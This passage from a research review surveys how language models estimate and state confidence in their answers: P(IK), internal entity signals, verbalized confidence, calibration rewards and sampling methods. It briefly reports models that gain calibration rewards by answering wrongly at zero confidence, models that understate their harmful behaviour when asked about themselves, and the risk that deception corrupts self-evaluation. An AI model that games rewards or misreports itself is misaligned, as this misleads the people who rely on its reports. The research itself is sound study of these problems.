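Keeping the full share wouldn't solve every problem, because a model can be right without knowing anything. Kadavath and colleagues give a counterexample from the AI researcher Owain Evans: "Name a composite integer in the range [1,100]". Of the whole numbers from 1 to 100, 74 are composite (above 1 and not prime), so a model that picks at random will be right about three times in four, and the question gets the label "I know". If the question asked for a prime instead, the same random picking would be right one time in four and the label would be "I don't know", even though the model understands equally little in both cases.

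Yes-or-no questions have the same weakness. A model that guesses at random will get more than 15 of 30 samples right on about 43% of these questions. Kadavath et al. acknowledge in a footnote that P(IK) can mislead in such cases, but they offer no correction. An obvious correction would be to compare the share of correct samples with the share expected from guessing, though that share is unknown for most free-text questions.

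Measuring how much the answers vary would identify the model that picks at random but, as with the Swedish lakes, would also count against a model that knows many good answers. Kadavath and colleagues tried a measure like this, using 200 samples per question. On programming problems, it separated success from failure less well as the models grew, because the larger models wrote a greater variety of correct programs.

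"I don't know" also covers very different situations. *Do Large Language Models Know What They Don't Know II?* (2026) builds its test from questions about invented entities, events after the end of the training data, obscure facts and values missing from a supplied document. A model could fail all of these questions, but a search engine would help with the obscure fact and not with the invented entity. The rodeo example adds another complication, since the same question moved from probably unknown to probably known when the prompt changed. The label therefore describes a model together with a prompt. (Kim and colleagues test how far it depends on the wording of the question.)

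A more serious objection is that P(IK) may measure how hard a question is in general. A model that has learned that questions about obscure rodeo halls are hard can predict its own failures without any information about itself. To test this, Kadavath and colleagues trained two 12-billion-parameter models on different text. Model A was trained on four passes through a high-quality dataset, and model B on one pass mixed with a larger amount of lower-quality web text. The models mostly got the same trivia questions right and wrong, so the comparison uses only the 650 questions that A alone got right and the 826 that B alone got right.

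| Group of questions | Average P(IK) from model A | Average P(IK) from model B |
|---|---|---|
| Only A was right | 0.463 | 0.409 |
| Only B was right | 0.408 | 0.477 |

Each model gave a higher P(IK) to the questions it could answer, by about 6 percentage points. If P(IK) measured only general difficulty, the gap between the two models' P(IK) should be about the same for both groups of questions. P(IK) therefore contains some information about the particular model, but the differences are too small for it to contain much.

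In a second experiment, Kadavath and colleagues trained both models to predict their own and each other's successes. The models predicted A's successes equally well, each with an AUROC of 0.863. B was better than A at predicting B's successes, with 0.872 against 0.846. Kadavath and colleagues call these results "mixed but encouraging", which seems fair.

The correctness labels come from human reference answers, which can be wrong. If the writer of a trivia question shares a popular misconception, a model that repeats it 30 times counts as knowing the answer, while a model that gives the true answer counts as not knowing it. Kadavath and colleagues acknowledge that their analysis doesn't separate the truth from what people say. They were mainly concerned with future systems that know things people don't, for which human references would be least reliable. They add that a model that had learned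 to deceive could also make its self-evaluations useless.

### Signals inside the model

P(IK) shows that a model can learn to predict whether it will answer correctly, but doesn't show what the prediction relies on. In *Do I Know This Entity?*, Ferrando, Obeso and colleagues (2024) investigated this in Gemma 2, a family of small Google models. They asked the models about basketball players, films, cities and songs. They classified an entity as "known" if the model got at least two of its attributes right and "unknown" if it got all of them wrong, and discarded the rest.

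They then used sparse autoencoders, which break a model's activations down into a few active components, many with a recognizable meaning. Across all four entity types, some components were active almost only for known entities and others almost only for unknown ones. Strengthening an "unknown" component made the smaller Gemma 2 chat model refuse nearly all questions about unknown entities, and could also make it refuse a question about a famous basketball player. When the researchers strengthened a "known" component, the model invented facts about a player who doesn't exist.

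These experiments are better evidence than a correlation, because changing the component changes the behavior. But recognizing a name is a crude substitute for knowing a fact, since a model may recognize a player and still not know where he was born. When Ferrando and colleagues looked for components that predicted wrong answers, the best one in a small Gemma chat model had an AUROC of only 0.73. They had also discarded the intermediate entities, which removed the hardest cases from their main comparison.

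Claude 3.5 Haiku seems to have a similar mechanism, which Lindsey, Gurnee and colleagues at Anthropic describe in *On the Biology of a Large Language Model* (2025). The model declines to answer by default, and components that recognize a known entity switch this default off. If they do so for a name that is merely familiar, the model may make something up. *Emergent Introspective Awareness in Large Language Models* (2026) points out that a model can use such a mechanism to answer questions about its own knowledge without examining its activations.

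Familiar names are a problem for other internal signals too. *Do LLMs Really Know What They Don't Know?* (Cheang, Chan and colleagues, 2025) compares two kinds of mistake. In one, a model that has learned nothing about Brenda Johnston says that she was born in Portland. In the other, a model says that Barack Obama was born in Chicago because it has learned a strong association between him and the city, which would give the right answer to a question about where he taught law. To sort the mistakes, the researchers blocked the flow of information from the person's name and measured how much the model's predictions changed. They used the average change for correct answers as the threshold between the two kinds.

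In Llama 3 8B, existing detection methods had an AUROC of 0.86 to 0.93 for mistakes that weren't based on a strong association. For mistakes that were, the AUROC was 0.48 to 0.69, so some methods did no better than chance. After the model was trained to refuse, its refusal rate was 82% for the first kind of mistake and 33% for the second. Cheang and colleagues conclude that the internal signals mostly reflect whether a model is recalling something, true or not. Their evidence comes from two small models, but it fits the limits of P(IK), since nothing about the recall shows that a strong association is false.

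### What still holds for newer models

The most robust finding from 2022 is that models can predict their successes better than chance. Barkan, Black and Sourbut (2025), in *Do Large Language Models Know What They Are Capable Of?*, asked GPT, Claude and Llama models for their probability of solving each of 1,140 Python tasks before they tried. Most had an AUROC above 0.5, and all overestimated how many tasks they would solve. The newest models tested were GPT 5.1 and Claude Sonnet 4.5, both from late 2025. The models stated these probabilities without any special training, so the results aren't directly comparable with those of the 2022 classifiers.

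The link between model size and self-knowledge looks weaker than it did in 2022, when Kadavath et al. found that larger models usually did better at both P(True) and P(IK). Barkan and colleagues found no such trend among GPT and Llama models, although the more capable Claude models were less overconfident and seemed to discriminate better.

They also tested whether experience helps. Each model received nine job offers in a row, with a 50% chance that it could do each job. It gained a dollar for each success and lost a dollar for each failure. After several jobs, the models' average predicted chance of success was still above 50%. GPT 4.1 hardly changed its behavior and earned almost nothing. Claude 3.5 Sonnet learned to accept only about half the offers and made a profit, although it had become no better at telling which jobs it could do.

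Models were still overconfident in 2026. *Blind Spots* (2026) asked models to estimate their chance of success on tasks in a computer terminal before they took any action. GLM-5.2, a large open model, overestimated its success rate by 13 percentage points on one benchmark and 15 on a harder one. The much smaller Qwen3.5-9B overestimated its rate by 38 and 41 points. P(True) is also still poorly calibrated without solved examples. *Generalized Correctness Models* (Xiao, Patil and colleagues, 2025) tested it this way on MMLU and found an ECE of about 0.22 for Llama 3.1 8B and 0.20 for Gemma 3 27B. P(True) still helped to separate right answers from wrong ones, with an AUROC of 0.81 for Llama and 0.71 for Gemma.

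Researchers disagree more about whether a model has information about its own correctness that other models lack. Xiao and colleagues trained Llama 3 70B to predict from the question alone whether it would answer correctly, much as in P(IK). Its predictions were right 77.6% of the time, while those of Qwen2.5 72B, an unrelated model, were right about Llama 78.2% of the time. They conclude that models have little or no private information about their own correctness. But these two figures are weak evidence for that, because Llama 3 70B answers 78.3% of MMLU questions correctly, so always predicting success would have done about as well.

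Ashuach, Gretz and colleagues (2026) ran a better test in *Masked by Consensus*, similar to the 2022 comparison of models A and B. They trained simple classifiers on one model's activations to predict which questions that model, or another, would answer correctly. Across all questions, a model's own activations were generally no more useful for predicting its successes than those of the best outside model. But the models were both right or both wrong on about 80% of factual questions, and this agreement can hide private information.

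On factual questions where the two models disagreed, a model's own activations had a small advantage, of 0.015 to 0.034 in AUROC on TriviaQA. The exact size of this advantage is hard to interpret, because selecting these questions handicaps the outside model by making signs of its own success misleading about the other model's. Even with this handicap, there was no consistent advantage in mathematics. Most of the models had only 7 to 9 billion parameters, but one with 32 billion gave similar results.

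This supports the cautious conclusion from 2022 that P(IK) probably reflects mostly general difficulty and, to a small extent, what the particular model has learned. It is unclear whether a model can put this model-specific part into words. In one experiment in *Do Vision-Language Models Know Their Own Visual Weaknesses?* (2026), Qwen3.5-9B learned to state how accurate it was on a given kind of question, but another model could work out the same thing from Qwen's answers.

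Models' predictions about their own behavior also seem not to draw on special knowledge of themselves. *Strangers to Themselves* (2026) asked models how often they would do things such as give in to pressure or misuse a tool, and compared the predictions with what they did. Asking about "capable AI agents in general" produced equally good predictions, and the largest models showed no clear sign of greater self-knowledge. Asking models about themselves did, however, reliably make them understate their harmful behavior.

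## How Lin et al. put confidence into words

An ordinary chatbot user never sees P(True) or P(IK). In *Teaching models to express their uncertainty in words*, Lin, Hilton and Evans (2022) trained OpenAI's GPT-3 to write its confidence after its answer, as in "Confidence: 61%" or "Confidence: Medium". They tested it on arithmetic, where copying human expressions of doubt wouldn't have helped because GPT-3's abilities differ so much from people's.

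### Three kinds of probability

Suppose GPT-3 answers the question "What is 952 − 55?" with "897". Lin and colleagues compare three ways of getting a confidence for that answer:

- The verbalized probability is the number or word that the model writes after the answer. GPT-3 needed training to do this well.
- The answer logit is the normalized probability of the tokens in "897". It needs no training.
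- The indirect logit is the probability of the token "True" when the prompt contains the question, the answer and the words "True/false". This is much like P(True), except that they fine-tuned the model on answers labeled true or false.

The answer logit depends on wording as well as belief, because the probability is split between phrasings of the same answer, such as "Vänern" and "Lake Vänern". Arithmetic answers have few paraphrases, but the probability is also split when a question has many correct answers. A model asked to name any number smaller than 100 may assign "37" a probability of only 2%, although that answer is certain to be right. The other two methods avoid this problem because they measure confidence in an answer that the model has already written.

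### One label for a whole type of question

The test questions come from CalibratedMath, a collection of 21 arithmetic tasks that range from addition to naming prime numbers. Lin and colleagues divided the tasks into sub-tasks by the number of digits and by format ("1000" or "1,000"). They made the training data from addition and subtraction in four steps:

1. Generate 100 questions for each sub-task and let GPT-3 answer them.
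2. Calculate the share of correct answers in the sub-task.
3. Attach that share to all 100 answers as their confidence label.
4. Fine-tune GPT-3 to write the label when it sees the question and the answer.

This gave about 10,000 examples. The answers stayed fixed throughout, so the training could improve only the confidence.

The third step loses the differences between questions in the same sub-task. Lin et al. give the example of "10 × 10 = 100", which might get a low-confidence label because GPT-3 fails at most two-digit multiplications. If it gets 20% of them right, the label is 20% for this answer and for a wrong answer to 47 × 83. Such labels are perfectly calibrated over the whole sub-task but don't discriminate between right and wrong answers within it.

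Training on these labels can even make a good model worse. Suppose a sub-task has two questions, and GPT-3 gets one right and one wrong. Both answers get the label 50%. A model that gave 100% to the right answer and 0% to the wrong one would have a perfect Brier score of 0. Training would push both numbers towards 50%, which scores 0.25. The researchers saw signs of this after about 2,700 examples, when GPT-3's stated confidence kept getting closer to the labels but its Brier score on the training questions stopped improving or got worse, so they ended the training there.

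In the version with words, each of five words covers a fifth of the scale. Accuracies of 61% and 79% get the same word, which the researchers convert back to 70%. If the two sub-tasks are equally large, these 9-point errors can cancel, as errors can inside an ECE bin. The top word converts to only 90%, so even an answer that is always right can't get full confidence.

For the "words" in their reported results, Lin et al. used the arbitrary names "john", "sam", "matt", "dan" and "tom", which had worked very slightly better than a scale from "lowest" to "highest". A program can convert these names into numbers, but the experiment didn't test whether GPT-3 uses words like "low" and "high" as people do.

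### Results on new kinds of question

Lin and colleagues tested the trained model on two sets of questions that weren't in its training data. The Multi-answer set contains questions with many correct answers, such as "Name any prime number smaller than 100". GPT-3's median accuracy was 65% on these questions, compared with 21% on the training questions. The other set, Multiply-divide, was somewhat harder than the training set.

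In the table, MSE is the Brier score times 100. MAD is a calibration error similar to ECE, but each bin holds the same number of answers. Lower is better for both. The constant guess gives every answer the same confidence, the one that minimizes MSE on the training set.

| Source of confidence | Multi-answer MSE | Multi-answer MAD | Multiply-divide MSE | Multiply-divide MAD |
|---|---|---|---|---|
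| Verbalized, numbers | 22.0 | 16.4 | 15.5 | 19.0 |
| Verbalized, five words | 29.0 | 24.0 | 12.7 | 10.6 |
| Answer logit | 37.4 | 33.7 | 10.4 | 9.4 |
| Indirect logit | 33.7 | 38.4 | 11.7 | 7.1 |
| Constant guess | 34.1 | 31.1 | 15.3 | 8.5 |

On Multi-answer, the stated numbers did much better than the constant guess, which was about 31 points too low because GPT-3 was right so much more often than in training. A constant guess equal to GPT-3's accuracy on the new questions would have had an MSE of about 24.4. The trained model's MSE was lower, at 22.0, even though it was still underconfident and had not been told that the new questions were easier for it.

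The Multiply-divide results are less impressive. The stated numbers had about the same MSE as the constant guess (15.5 against 15.3) and a much worse calibration error (19.0 against 8.5). The untrained answer logit had the lowest MSE. The five words did better than the numbers on Multiply-divide and worse on Multi-answer, so the coarseness of the scale was probably not the main problem.

The training labels seem to limit how far the skill transfers. When Lin et al. trained the model on Multiply-divide instead, its stated confidence had an MSE of 36.3 on Multi-answer, compared with 40.1 for a constant guess. Few of the Multiply-divide labels were above 50%, but most Multi-answer tasks required numbers in that range. Lin et al. suspect that the model wrote a percentage only if that exact number had appeared in training.

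What did GPT-3 learn? One possibility is a crude rule, such as giving low confidence to questions with large numbers. To test this, the researchers fitted a simple statistical model to the number of digits, the operation and the number format. Its MSE was 29.7 on Multi-answer and 17.7 on Multiply-divide. They compared this with the five-word version of GPT-3, which was clearly better on Multiply-divide but hardly better on Multi-answer, at 29.0. Better evidence that GPT-3 already had useful information is that 50 examples in the prompt, with no fine-tuning, worked almost as well as fine-tuning. (For this test the researchers averaged the model's five most probable confidence tokens.)

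I think the study shows that a model can learn to state its confidence in a way that carries over to somewhat different arithmetic. It doesn't show that the same training would work for history or medicine, and the researchers left that question to later work.

### Labels for single questions

An obvious fix is to label each question separately. In *Enhancing Confidence Expression in Large Language Models Through Learning from Past Experience*, Han, Li and colleagues (2024) put each question to a model many times, changing the wording and shuffling any answer options. They labeled the question with the share of answers that were correct, so an easy multiplication would no longer get a low label just because other questions in its group were hard.

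They compared question-level labels with labels shared by groups of questions of similar difficulty. For a 13-billion-parameter Llama 2 model, question-level labels reduced the expected calibration error from 26.8% to 18.8% on grade-school math and from 21.8% to 14.7% on common-sense questions. On two sets of Chinese questions, another 13-billion-parameter model's error fell from 24.2% to 17.4% and from 19.9% to 7.8%.

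These labels still don't separate right answers from wrong ones. If the model got a question right six times in ten, Han and colleagues attached "60%" to a correct answer and left the wrong ones out of the training data, for fear of teaching the model to repeat them. They included wrong answers only for questions the model had always failed. The training data therefore contained no mistakes on questions the model could sometimes answer, where a warning would be especially useful.

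### Rewarding good confidence

Lin and colleagues thought reinforcement learning with a proper scoring rule would be more principled, but supervised training was easier through OpenAI's service. In reinforcement learning, the model produces an output, a program scores it, and training makes high-scoring outputs more likely, so nobody has to decide in advance what the right confidence is.

Suppose a model is right on 70% of one kind of question, and its reward is minus the squared difference between its confidence and the outcome. If it always states 100%, its average reward is −0.30. At 50% it is −0.25, and at 70% it is −0.21, the highest possible with a single number. If the model can tell the easy questions from the hard ones, it can get a higher reward by stating a different confidence for each group. The grader still marks each answer only right or wrong, but the researcher no longer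 has to choose which answers get the same confidence.

Bani-Harouni, Pellegrini and colleagues (2025) used the logarithmic score in *Rewarding Doubt*. The reward is log p after a correct answer and log(1 − p) after a wrong one. The model first answered a question and then stated its confidence as a whole number from 0 to 10, and only the second step counted for training. They clipped the extreme values because the logarithm of zero is undefined.

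On trivia questions, this reduced the ECE of Llama 3 8B from 0.346 to 0.023 and raised its AUROC from 0.59 to 0.86, while accuracy stayed at 63%. A classifier trained on the model's activations had a similar ECE (0.019) but a lower AUROC (0.82).

The improvement carried over unevenly to new subjects. On medical exam questions, the ECE fell from 0.448 to 0.115. On common-sense questions, it rose slightly from 0.282 to 0.293, although the AUROC also rose, from 0.54 to 0.64. Some other models remained less well calibrated even on trivia, with an ECE of 0.13 for Qwen 2.5 7B.

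### When a model gains by being wrong

Rewarding Doubt trains only the confidence. If the answers are trained at the same time, a reward for calibration alone has an absurd solution, which is to give a deliberately wrong answer with 0% confidence. Damani, Puri and colleagues (2025), in *Beyond Binary Rewards*, prevented this by adding a point for a correct answer. With confidence q, the reward is

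1 − (1 − q)² for a correct answer, and −q² for a wrong one.

If the model has a probability p of being right and states it honestly, its average reward is p². This is above zero unless p is zero, and it rises with p, so the model gains by giving the best answer it can.

The balance between the two parts matters. The next table shows the average reward for an honest attempt with a 30% or an 80% chance of success, and for a deliberate mistake with 0% confidence.

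| Reward | Honest attempt, 30% chance | Honest attempt, 80% chance | Deliberate mistake |
|---|---|---|---|
| Calibration only | −0.21 | −0.16 | 0 |
| Correctness plus calibration | 0.09 | 0.64 | 0 |
| Correctness plus twice the calibration term | −0.12 | 0.48 | 0 |

With the last reward, a model gains by giving up on every question that it has less than a 50% chance of getting right.

Tan, Lin and colleagues (2026), in *On the effectiveness of reward functions in reinforcement learning for confidence calibration*, showed that this happens in practice. They trained Qwen 2.5 3B with different rewards. Its accuracy on easy math problems was 0.03% when they rewarded only calibration and 95% when they rewarded only correctness. Some models trained with flawed rewards answered "Unknown" with a confidence of 0.

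Doubling the calibration term did subtler damage. On a set of questions about supplied documents, with relevant documents missing for some, accuracy fell from 21% to 10% on the hard questions and from 63% to 53% on the easy ones. One of the math datasets showed no such drop, while accuracy on another collapsed. With Damani and colleagues' reward, accuracy stayed close to that of ordinary training.

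Damani and colleagues tested their reward on a 7-billion-parameter Qwen model, also using questions with some of the relevant documents removed. Ordinary reinforcement learning, which rewards only correctness, gave an accuracy of 63.0% and an ECE of 0.37. The combined reward gave 62.1% and 0.03. On six other datasets, however, the average ECE with the combined reward was 0.21, which was much better than the 0.46 after ordinary training but still far from good.

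Their model also reasoned about its uncertainty before stating a number. When they told the trained model to skip this step, its ECE on the original questions rose from 0.03 to 0.09. Adding the step to the ordinary model reduced its ECE only from 0.37 to 0.34, so most of the improvement came from the reward.

The trained model's confidences could still be inconsistent. When it answered the same question several times and gave different answers, only one of which could be right, the confidences sometimes added up to more than 100%, especially on unfamiliar datasets.

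Researchers are still changing the reward. *From Entropy to Calibrated Uncertainty* (2026) trains a model towards a target based on entropy instead of on whether its answer is right, and *RL-ARC* (2026) also uses the confidence a model expresses during its reasoning. Most of the experiments use models with fewer than 10 billion parameters, so it is unclear how well the method works for the largest models.

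### How people read the words

A calibrated number helps only if the reader understands it, and phrases such as "likely" or "almost certain" don't correspond to exact numbers. Psychologists have studied how people interpret these phrases in medicine, climate policy and intelligence work. A chatbot's user also sees a fluent explanation, which may sound convincing whatever the model's confidence.

In *What Large Language Models Know and What People Think They Know*, Steyvers, Tejeda and colleagues (2024) showed each of 301 participants 40 questions with a model's answers and explanations, and asked them to estimate the chance that each answer was correct. GPT-3.5 and PaLM 2 answered multiple-choice exam questions, and a version of GPT-4o answered trivia questions. The researchers took the models' own confidence from token probabilities, using P(True) for the trivia.

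When people read the models' usual explanations, they were only slightly better than chance at telling right answers from wrong ones (AUROC of 0.59 to 0.60, compared with 0.75 to 0.78 for the models' own confidence). People also tended to overestimate the models' accuracy. They may do so by less in everyday use, because the researchers deliberately included many questions on which the models had low confidence.

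In a second experiment, the explanations varied in length and began with "I am not sure", "I am somewhat sure", "I am sure" or a close variant. People trusted the answers more when the wording was more confident. They also trusted longer explanations more, although length didn't help them recognize mistakes. Their AUROC was 0.54 with long explanations and 0.57 when they saw only the answer and the phrase.

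The researchers then kept only the ratings where the phrase matched the model's confidence, for instance where "not sure" came with a low number. In these cases people were better calibrated and better at recognizing mistakes, so three coarse levels were enough to convey some useful information. But this was a simulation based on existing ratings, and nobody used a system that chose its wording this way. The matched phrases also didn't help people answer the multiple-choice questions themselves, probably because they didn't know enough to correct the model.

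### Whether the words match the model

A calibrated model's stated confidence may not reflect its own uncertainty. Lin and colleagues point out that a model could be calibrated just by imitating a calibrated person. Their sub-task labels allow a similar mismatch. A model may be calibrated across all two-digit multiplications while giving "20%" as its confidence that 10 × 10 = 100, even though it is practically certain of that answer.

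*Can Large Language Models Faithfully Express Their Intrinsic Uncertainty in Words?* (2024) therefore tests a different property, which it calls faithfulness. An answer is faithful if each claim sounds as certain as the model is of that claim. In the paper's example, an answer calls Barack Obama an American politician and then adds, "I think he was born in 1961, but I'm not sure." A single confidence level for the whole answer would not show that only the second claim is hedged. A faithful answer can still be wrong, since a model may be confident in something false.

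The usual explanations in the experiment by Steyvers and colleagues probably weren't faithful in this sense. The models had information about which answers were likely to be wrong, but very little of it reached the reader. Steyvers and colleagues suggest that training on human preferences may be one cause, since people tend to prefer long, detailed explanations.

*Teaching Language Models to Faithfully Express their Uncertainty* (2025) tries to correct such mismatches by fine-tuning models on answers with suitable hedges. It scores the results with a language model that picks out the claims and judges how certain each one sounds. This is much cheaper than asking hundreds of people, but the score depends on whether the model interprets a phrase like "I think" as a human reader would.

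## How Xiong et al. elicit confidence by prompting and sampling

Lin and colleagues had to fine-tune GPT-3 before it could state its confidence well, but most users of a commercial model can only send it text and read the reply. In *Can LLMs Express Their Uncertainty?* (2023, final version 2024), Xiong, Hu and colleagues tested how much these users can learn about a model's reliability from its replies alone.

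Xiong et al. divide the problem of eliciting confidence into three choices: how to ask the model for its confidence, how to collect several answers to the same question, and how to turn those answers into one number.

### Five ways to ask

| Prompt | What the model has to do |
|---|---|
| Vanilla | Give an answer and a confidence from 0 to 100% |
| Chain of thought | Reason step by step, then give an answer and a confidence |
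| Self-probing | Judge, in a separate chat, how likely a proposed answer is to be correct |
| Multi-step | Give a confidence for each step of the reasoning |
| Top-K | Give the K best guesses, with a probability for each |

Self-probing is close to P(True), except that the confidence score is a number the model writes rather than one read from its token probabilities. Self-probing is based on the observation that people spot other people's mistakes more easily than their own. Top-K is meant to reduce overconfidence by making the model consider other answers.

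With the multi-step prompt, the researchers multiply the step confidences to get the overall confidence. If a model gives 95% to each of five steps, the result is 77%. This is valid if mistakes in different steps are independent and any one of them makes the answer wrong. But a model that misreads the question may get every step wrong for the same reason, and a later step may correct an earlier mistake. The result also depends on how many steps the model uses, so the same argument written as ten steps at 95% each would get only 60%.

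### From several answers to one number

Xiong and colleagues collected several answers to each question, most simply by sending the same prompt five times at a temperature of 0.7. They also paraphrased the question, and added misleading hints such as "I think the answer might be...", on the theory that such hints won't change a confident model's answer.

They then combined the answers in one of three ways. Consistency is the share of the M samples that match the answer under evaluation:

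Consistency = (1/M) × Σᵢ matchᵢ

Here matchᵢ is 1 if sample i gives the same answer and 0 if it doesn't. Avg-Conf also uses Cᵢ, the confidence that the model stated with sample i:

Avg-Conf = Σᵢ (matchᵢ × Cᵢ) / Σᵢ Cᵢ

Suppose a model answers A, A and B, with stated confidences of 90%, 80% and 90%. Consistency gives A a score of 2/3, or 0.67. Avg-Conf gives it (0.9 + 0.8) / (0.9 + 0.8 + 0.9), or 0.65.

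Avg-Conf is one answer's share of the total stated confidence, not an average as its name suggests, so the overall level of confidence cancels out. If two of three answers are A, Avg-Conf for A is 0.67 whether the model states 90% with all three answers or 30% with all three, although most users would treat those two sets of answers very differently. A model that gives the same answer five times, with a stated confidence of 10% each time, gets an Avg-Conf of 1.

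Pair-Rank works with the top-K prompt and uses the order of the guesses. It looks for the set of probabilities that best explains the rankings, assuming that answer u comes before answer v with probability

P(u) / (P(u) + P(v)).

If a model lists only Vänern and Vättern, and puts Vänern first in four lists out of five, Pair-Rank gives Vänern 80%. Xiong and colleagues group Pair-Rank with Avg-Conf as a method that uses verbalized confidence, but its formula does not use the stated numbers, so a list with Vänern at 90% and Vättern at 5% counts the same as one with Vänern at 50% and Vättern at 45%.

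Consistency and Avg-Conf need a rule for when two answers match. This is easy in the study because each question has one correct short answer, such as a number or an option letter. The study leaves summaries and open-ended questions to later work. For those, exact matching would count paraphrases as disagreement, which semantic entropy addresses by matching meanings.

### Overconfidence in 2023

Xiong et al. test GPT-3, GPT-3.5, GPT-4, Vicuna 13B and Llama 2 70B on questions from eight datasets. The datasets cover common sense, arithmetic, professional law, business ethics, and symbolic tasks such as working out dates.

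With the vanilla prompt, most stated confidences fell between 80% and 100% and were multiples of five, whether or not the answers were right. Xiong and colleagues suspect that the models were imitating how people express confidence. The average ECE ranged from 0.52 for GPT-3 to 0.18 for GPT-4. GPT-4 was also best at separating right answers from wrong ones, but with an average AUROC of only 0.63.

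Better prompts reduced the ECE, though not always for the reason one would hope. These are the results for GPT-3.5 on grade-school math (GSM8K) and professional law:

| Prompt | Math accuracy | Math ECE | Math AUROC | Law accuracy | Law ECE | Law AUROC |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Vanilla | 28% | 0.66 | 0.65 | 46% | 0.44 | 0.50 |
| Chain of thought | 80% | 0.10 | 0.55 | 52% | 0.37 | 0.49 |
| Multi-step | 76% | 0.22 | 0.60 | 50% | 0.27 | 0.49 |
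| Top-K | 23% | 0.20 | 0.59 | 42% | 0.17 | 0.59 |

Chain of thought cut the math ECE from 0.66 to 0.10 because GPT-3.5 solved far more of the problems. The model's confidence hardly had to change, and the model became worse at separating right answers from wrong ones. On business ethics, where chain of thought lowered accuracy from 67% to 61%, the ECE rose from 0.23 to 0.30. With chain of thought, GPT-4 got 93.6% of the math problems right and stated 100% confidence every time. Its ECE was only 0.064, but its confidence couldn't help anyone find the mistakes.

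Top-K lowered GPT-3.5's ECE on math and law because the model stated lower confidence. Its accuracy fell slightly on both, so higher accuracy can't explain the improvement, though Xiong and colleagues attribute most of the gains from these prompts to it. The size of the effect on math is uncertain, since another table in the paper gives the top-K ECE as 0.40. No prompt was best everywhere, but top-K worked best overall for GPT-3.5, and self-probing gave the most consistent gains for GPT-4.

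Giving the model a persona made little difference to its calibration. GPT-3.5 had an ECE of 0.27 when told it was "a confident GPT" and 0.28 when told it was "a cautious GPT".

### What sampling added

Sampling helped separate right answers from wrong ones more than prompting did. The next table compares GPT-3.5's stated confidence in a single answer with the consistency among five answers. Both methods used chain of thought, and the averages cover five datasets.

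| Method | Average ECE | Average AUROC | Math AUROC | Law AUROC |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| One answer, stated confidence | 0.25 | 0.56 | 0.55 | 0.52 |
| Five answers, same prompt | 0.19 | 0.73 | 0.93 | 0.66 |
| Five answers, misleading hints | 0.17 | 0.70 | 0.89 | 0.59 |
| Five answers, paraphrased questions | 0.24 | 0.69 | 0.74 | 0.61 |

The large jump on math probably reflects the many ways a calculation can go wrong. A model that makes random slips will rarely get the same wrong number five times. On yes-or-no common-sense questions, repeating the prompt raised the AUROC only from 0.60 to 0.61. Wrong answers to these questions can easily agree because there is only one possible wrong answer.

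More samples helped, with diminishing returns, but five samples take about five times as much compute as one. With five samples, the consistency score can also take only six values, from 0 to 1 in steps of 0.2. The researchers give this coarseness as one reason to use the stated confidences as well.

The evidence for using Pair-Rank or Avg-Conf instead of consistency is mixed. On GPT-4 with the top-K prompt, Pair-Rank had the lowest average ECE, at 0.069 compared with 0.12 for consistency, and its ECE on sports questions was 0.028. Avg-Conf had the highest AUROC on five of six datasets. On the sixth, grade-school math, its AUROC was 0.41, which is worse than chance, so its average of 0.67 only equaled that of consistency. Xiong and colleagues recommend the top-K prompt with repeated sampling, followed by Pair-Rank if the exact probabilities matter or Avg-Conf if the aim is to catch mistakes,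 though Avg-Conf is probably a poor choice for catching arithmetic mistakes.

Xiong et al. also compared verbalized confidence with methods that read token probabilities, and reported AUROCs of 0.522 and 0.605 respectively. They call this gap narrow, but the comparison used only GPT-3, and neither figure is far above chance. The scores also varied with the prompt. With top-K, the average AUROC was 0.54 for stated confidence and 0.60 for length-adjusted token probability. With chain of thought, the averages were 0.50 and 0.56. This is weak evidence about models that are better at stating their confidence or have more informative probabilities.

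### Agreement and shared errors

If five samples from one model all name the same lake, their agreement is much weaker evidence than agreement among five independently written encyclopedias, because the samples share the same training and therefore the same misconceptions.

Suppose a model has wrongly learned that Vättern is Sweden's largest lake and gives that answer 95% of the time. There is a 77% chance that all five samples will say Vättern, in which case consistency gives the false answer a perfect score. Taking 500 samples wouldn't help, because the score would settle near 95%, the rate at which the model says Vättern, even though the answer is false. Xiong and colleagues acknowledge that sampling approximates the model's own distribution and fails where that distribution is wrong.

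In *Examining LLMs' Uncertainty Expression Towards Questions Outside Parametric Knowledge*, Liu, Wang and colleagues (2023) asked 2023 models to rate their confidence from 0 to 10. Some of the questions were about invented animals, foods or medicines. For the strongest commercial models, higher ratings tended to go with more correct answers and fewer refusals. The researchers then had GPT-4 judge how confident the answers sounded, and checked its judgments by hand. How confident an answer sounded was a considerably worse guide to accuracy than the stated rating, because models rarely hedged unless asked to.

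### Stated confidence in newer models

Overconfidence is still common on hard questions, but it can no longer be assumed for every model or test. *Confidence Calibration in Large Language Models* (Michael, BenShushan and colleagues, 2026) reports an average stated confidence of 88% and an accuracy of 79% across 11 models from 2024 and 2025. The models were overconfident on difficult logic puzzles from a law school admission test. On easier science and reading questions, all but the smallest were underconfident.

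Michael and colleagues varied the difficulty without changing the subject by asking the models to guess the age at which a person of a given sex and current age would die, and to state the probability that the guess was within 1, 5, 10 or 20 years of the truth. The correct probabilities came from life tables. The models were more confident about wider ranges, but their confidence didn't rise enough. For the one-year range, average confidence was 34% and the true probability was about 10%. For the 20-year range, average confidence was 81% and the true probability was 92%.

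The five reasoning models, which are trained to work through a problem at length before answering, did much better than the six ordinary chat models:

| | Reasoning models | Chat models |
|---|---|---|
| Average stated confidence | 53.5% | 66.5% |
| Average true probability | 54.2% | 52.8% |
| ECE | 0.037 | 0.150 |
| Correlation between confidence and true probability | 0.94 | 0.48 |
| Confidences that were multiples of 5% | 61% | 91% |

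The reasoning models were o3, DeepSeek-R1, Gemini 2.5 Pro, and Claude Sonnet 3.7 and 4. Their good results show that stated confidence can be well calibrated on this task, but questions about life expectancy, unlike trivia questions, make it fairly obvious that the model should think in probabilities. The study also dropped 54 answers that expressed uncertainty with phrases like "maybe" or "I'm not sure" instead of in the required format, because the researchers had no rule for scoring them.

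Newer models differ a lot from one another. *ConfidenceBench* (ffrench-Constant, Huang and colleagues, 2026) tested 15 models on 200 private multiple-choice questions about physical situations, calculations, the exact wording of famous texts, and facts a model could hardly know, such as the color of a particular kiosk in Madrid. Claude Opus 4.6 was underconfident on all four types and tied for the best Brier score, 0.103. Gemini 3.1 Flash-Lite scored 0.367. Five models did worse than 0.1875, the score a model would get by guessing at random and always stating 25% confidence.

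They scored every refusal as a random guess at 25% confidence. Most refusals to quote a text were about copyright, so a model that wouldn't quote *Harry Potter* was scored the same way as a model that didn't know the words. But excluding refusals would have let a model improve its score by refusing the hard questions.

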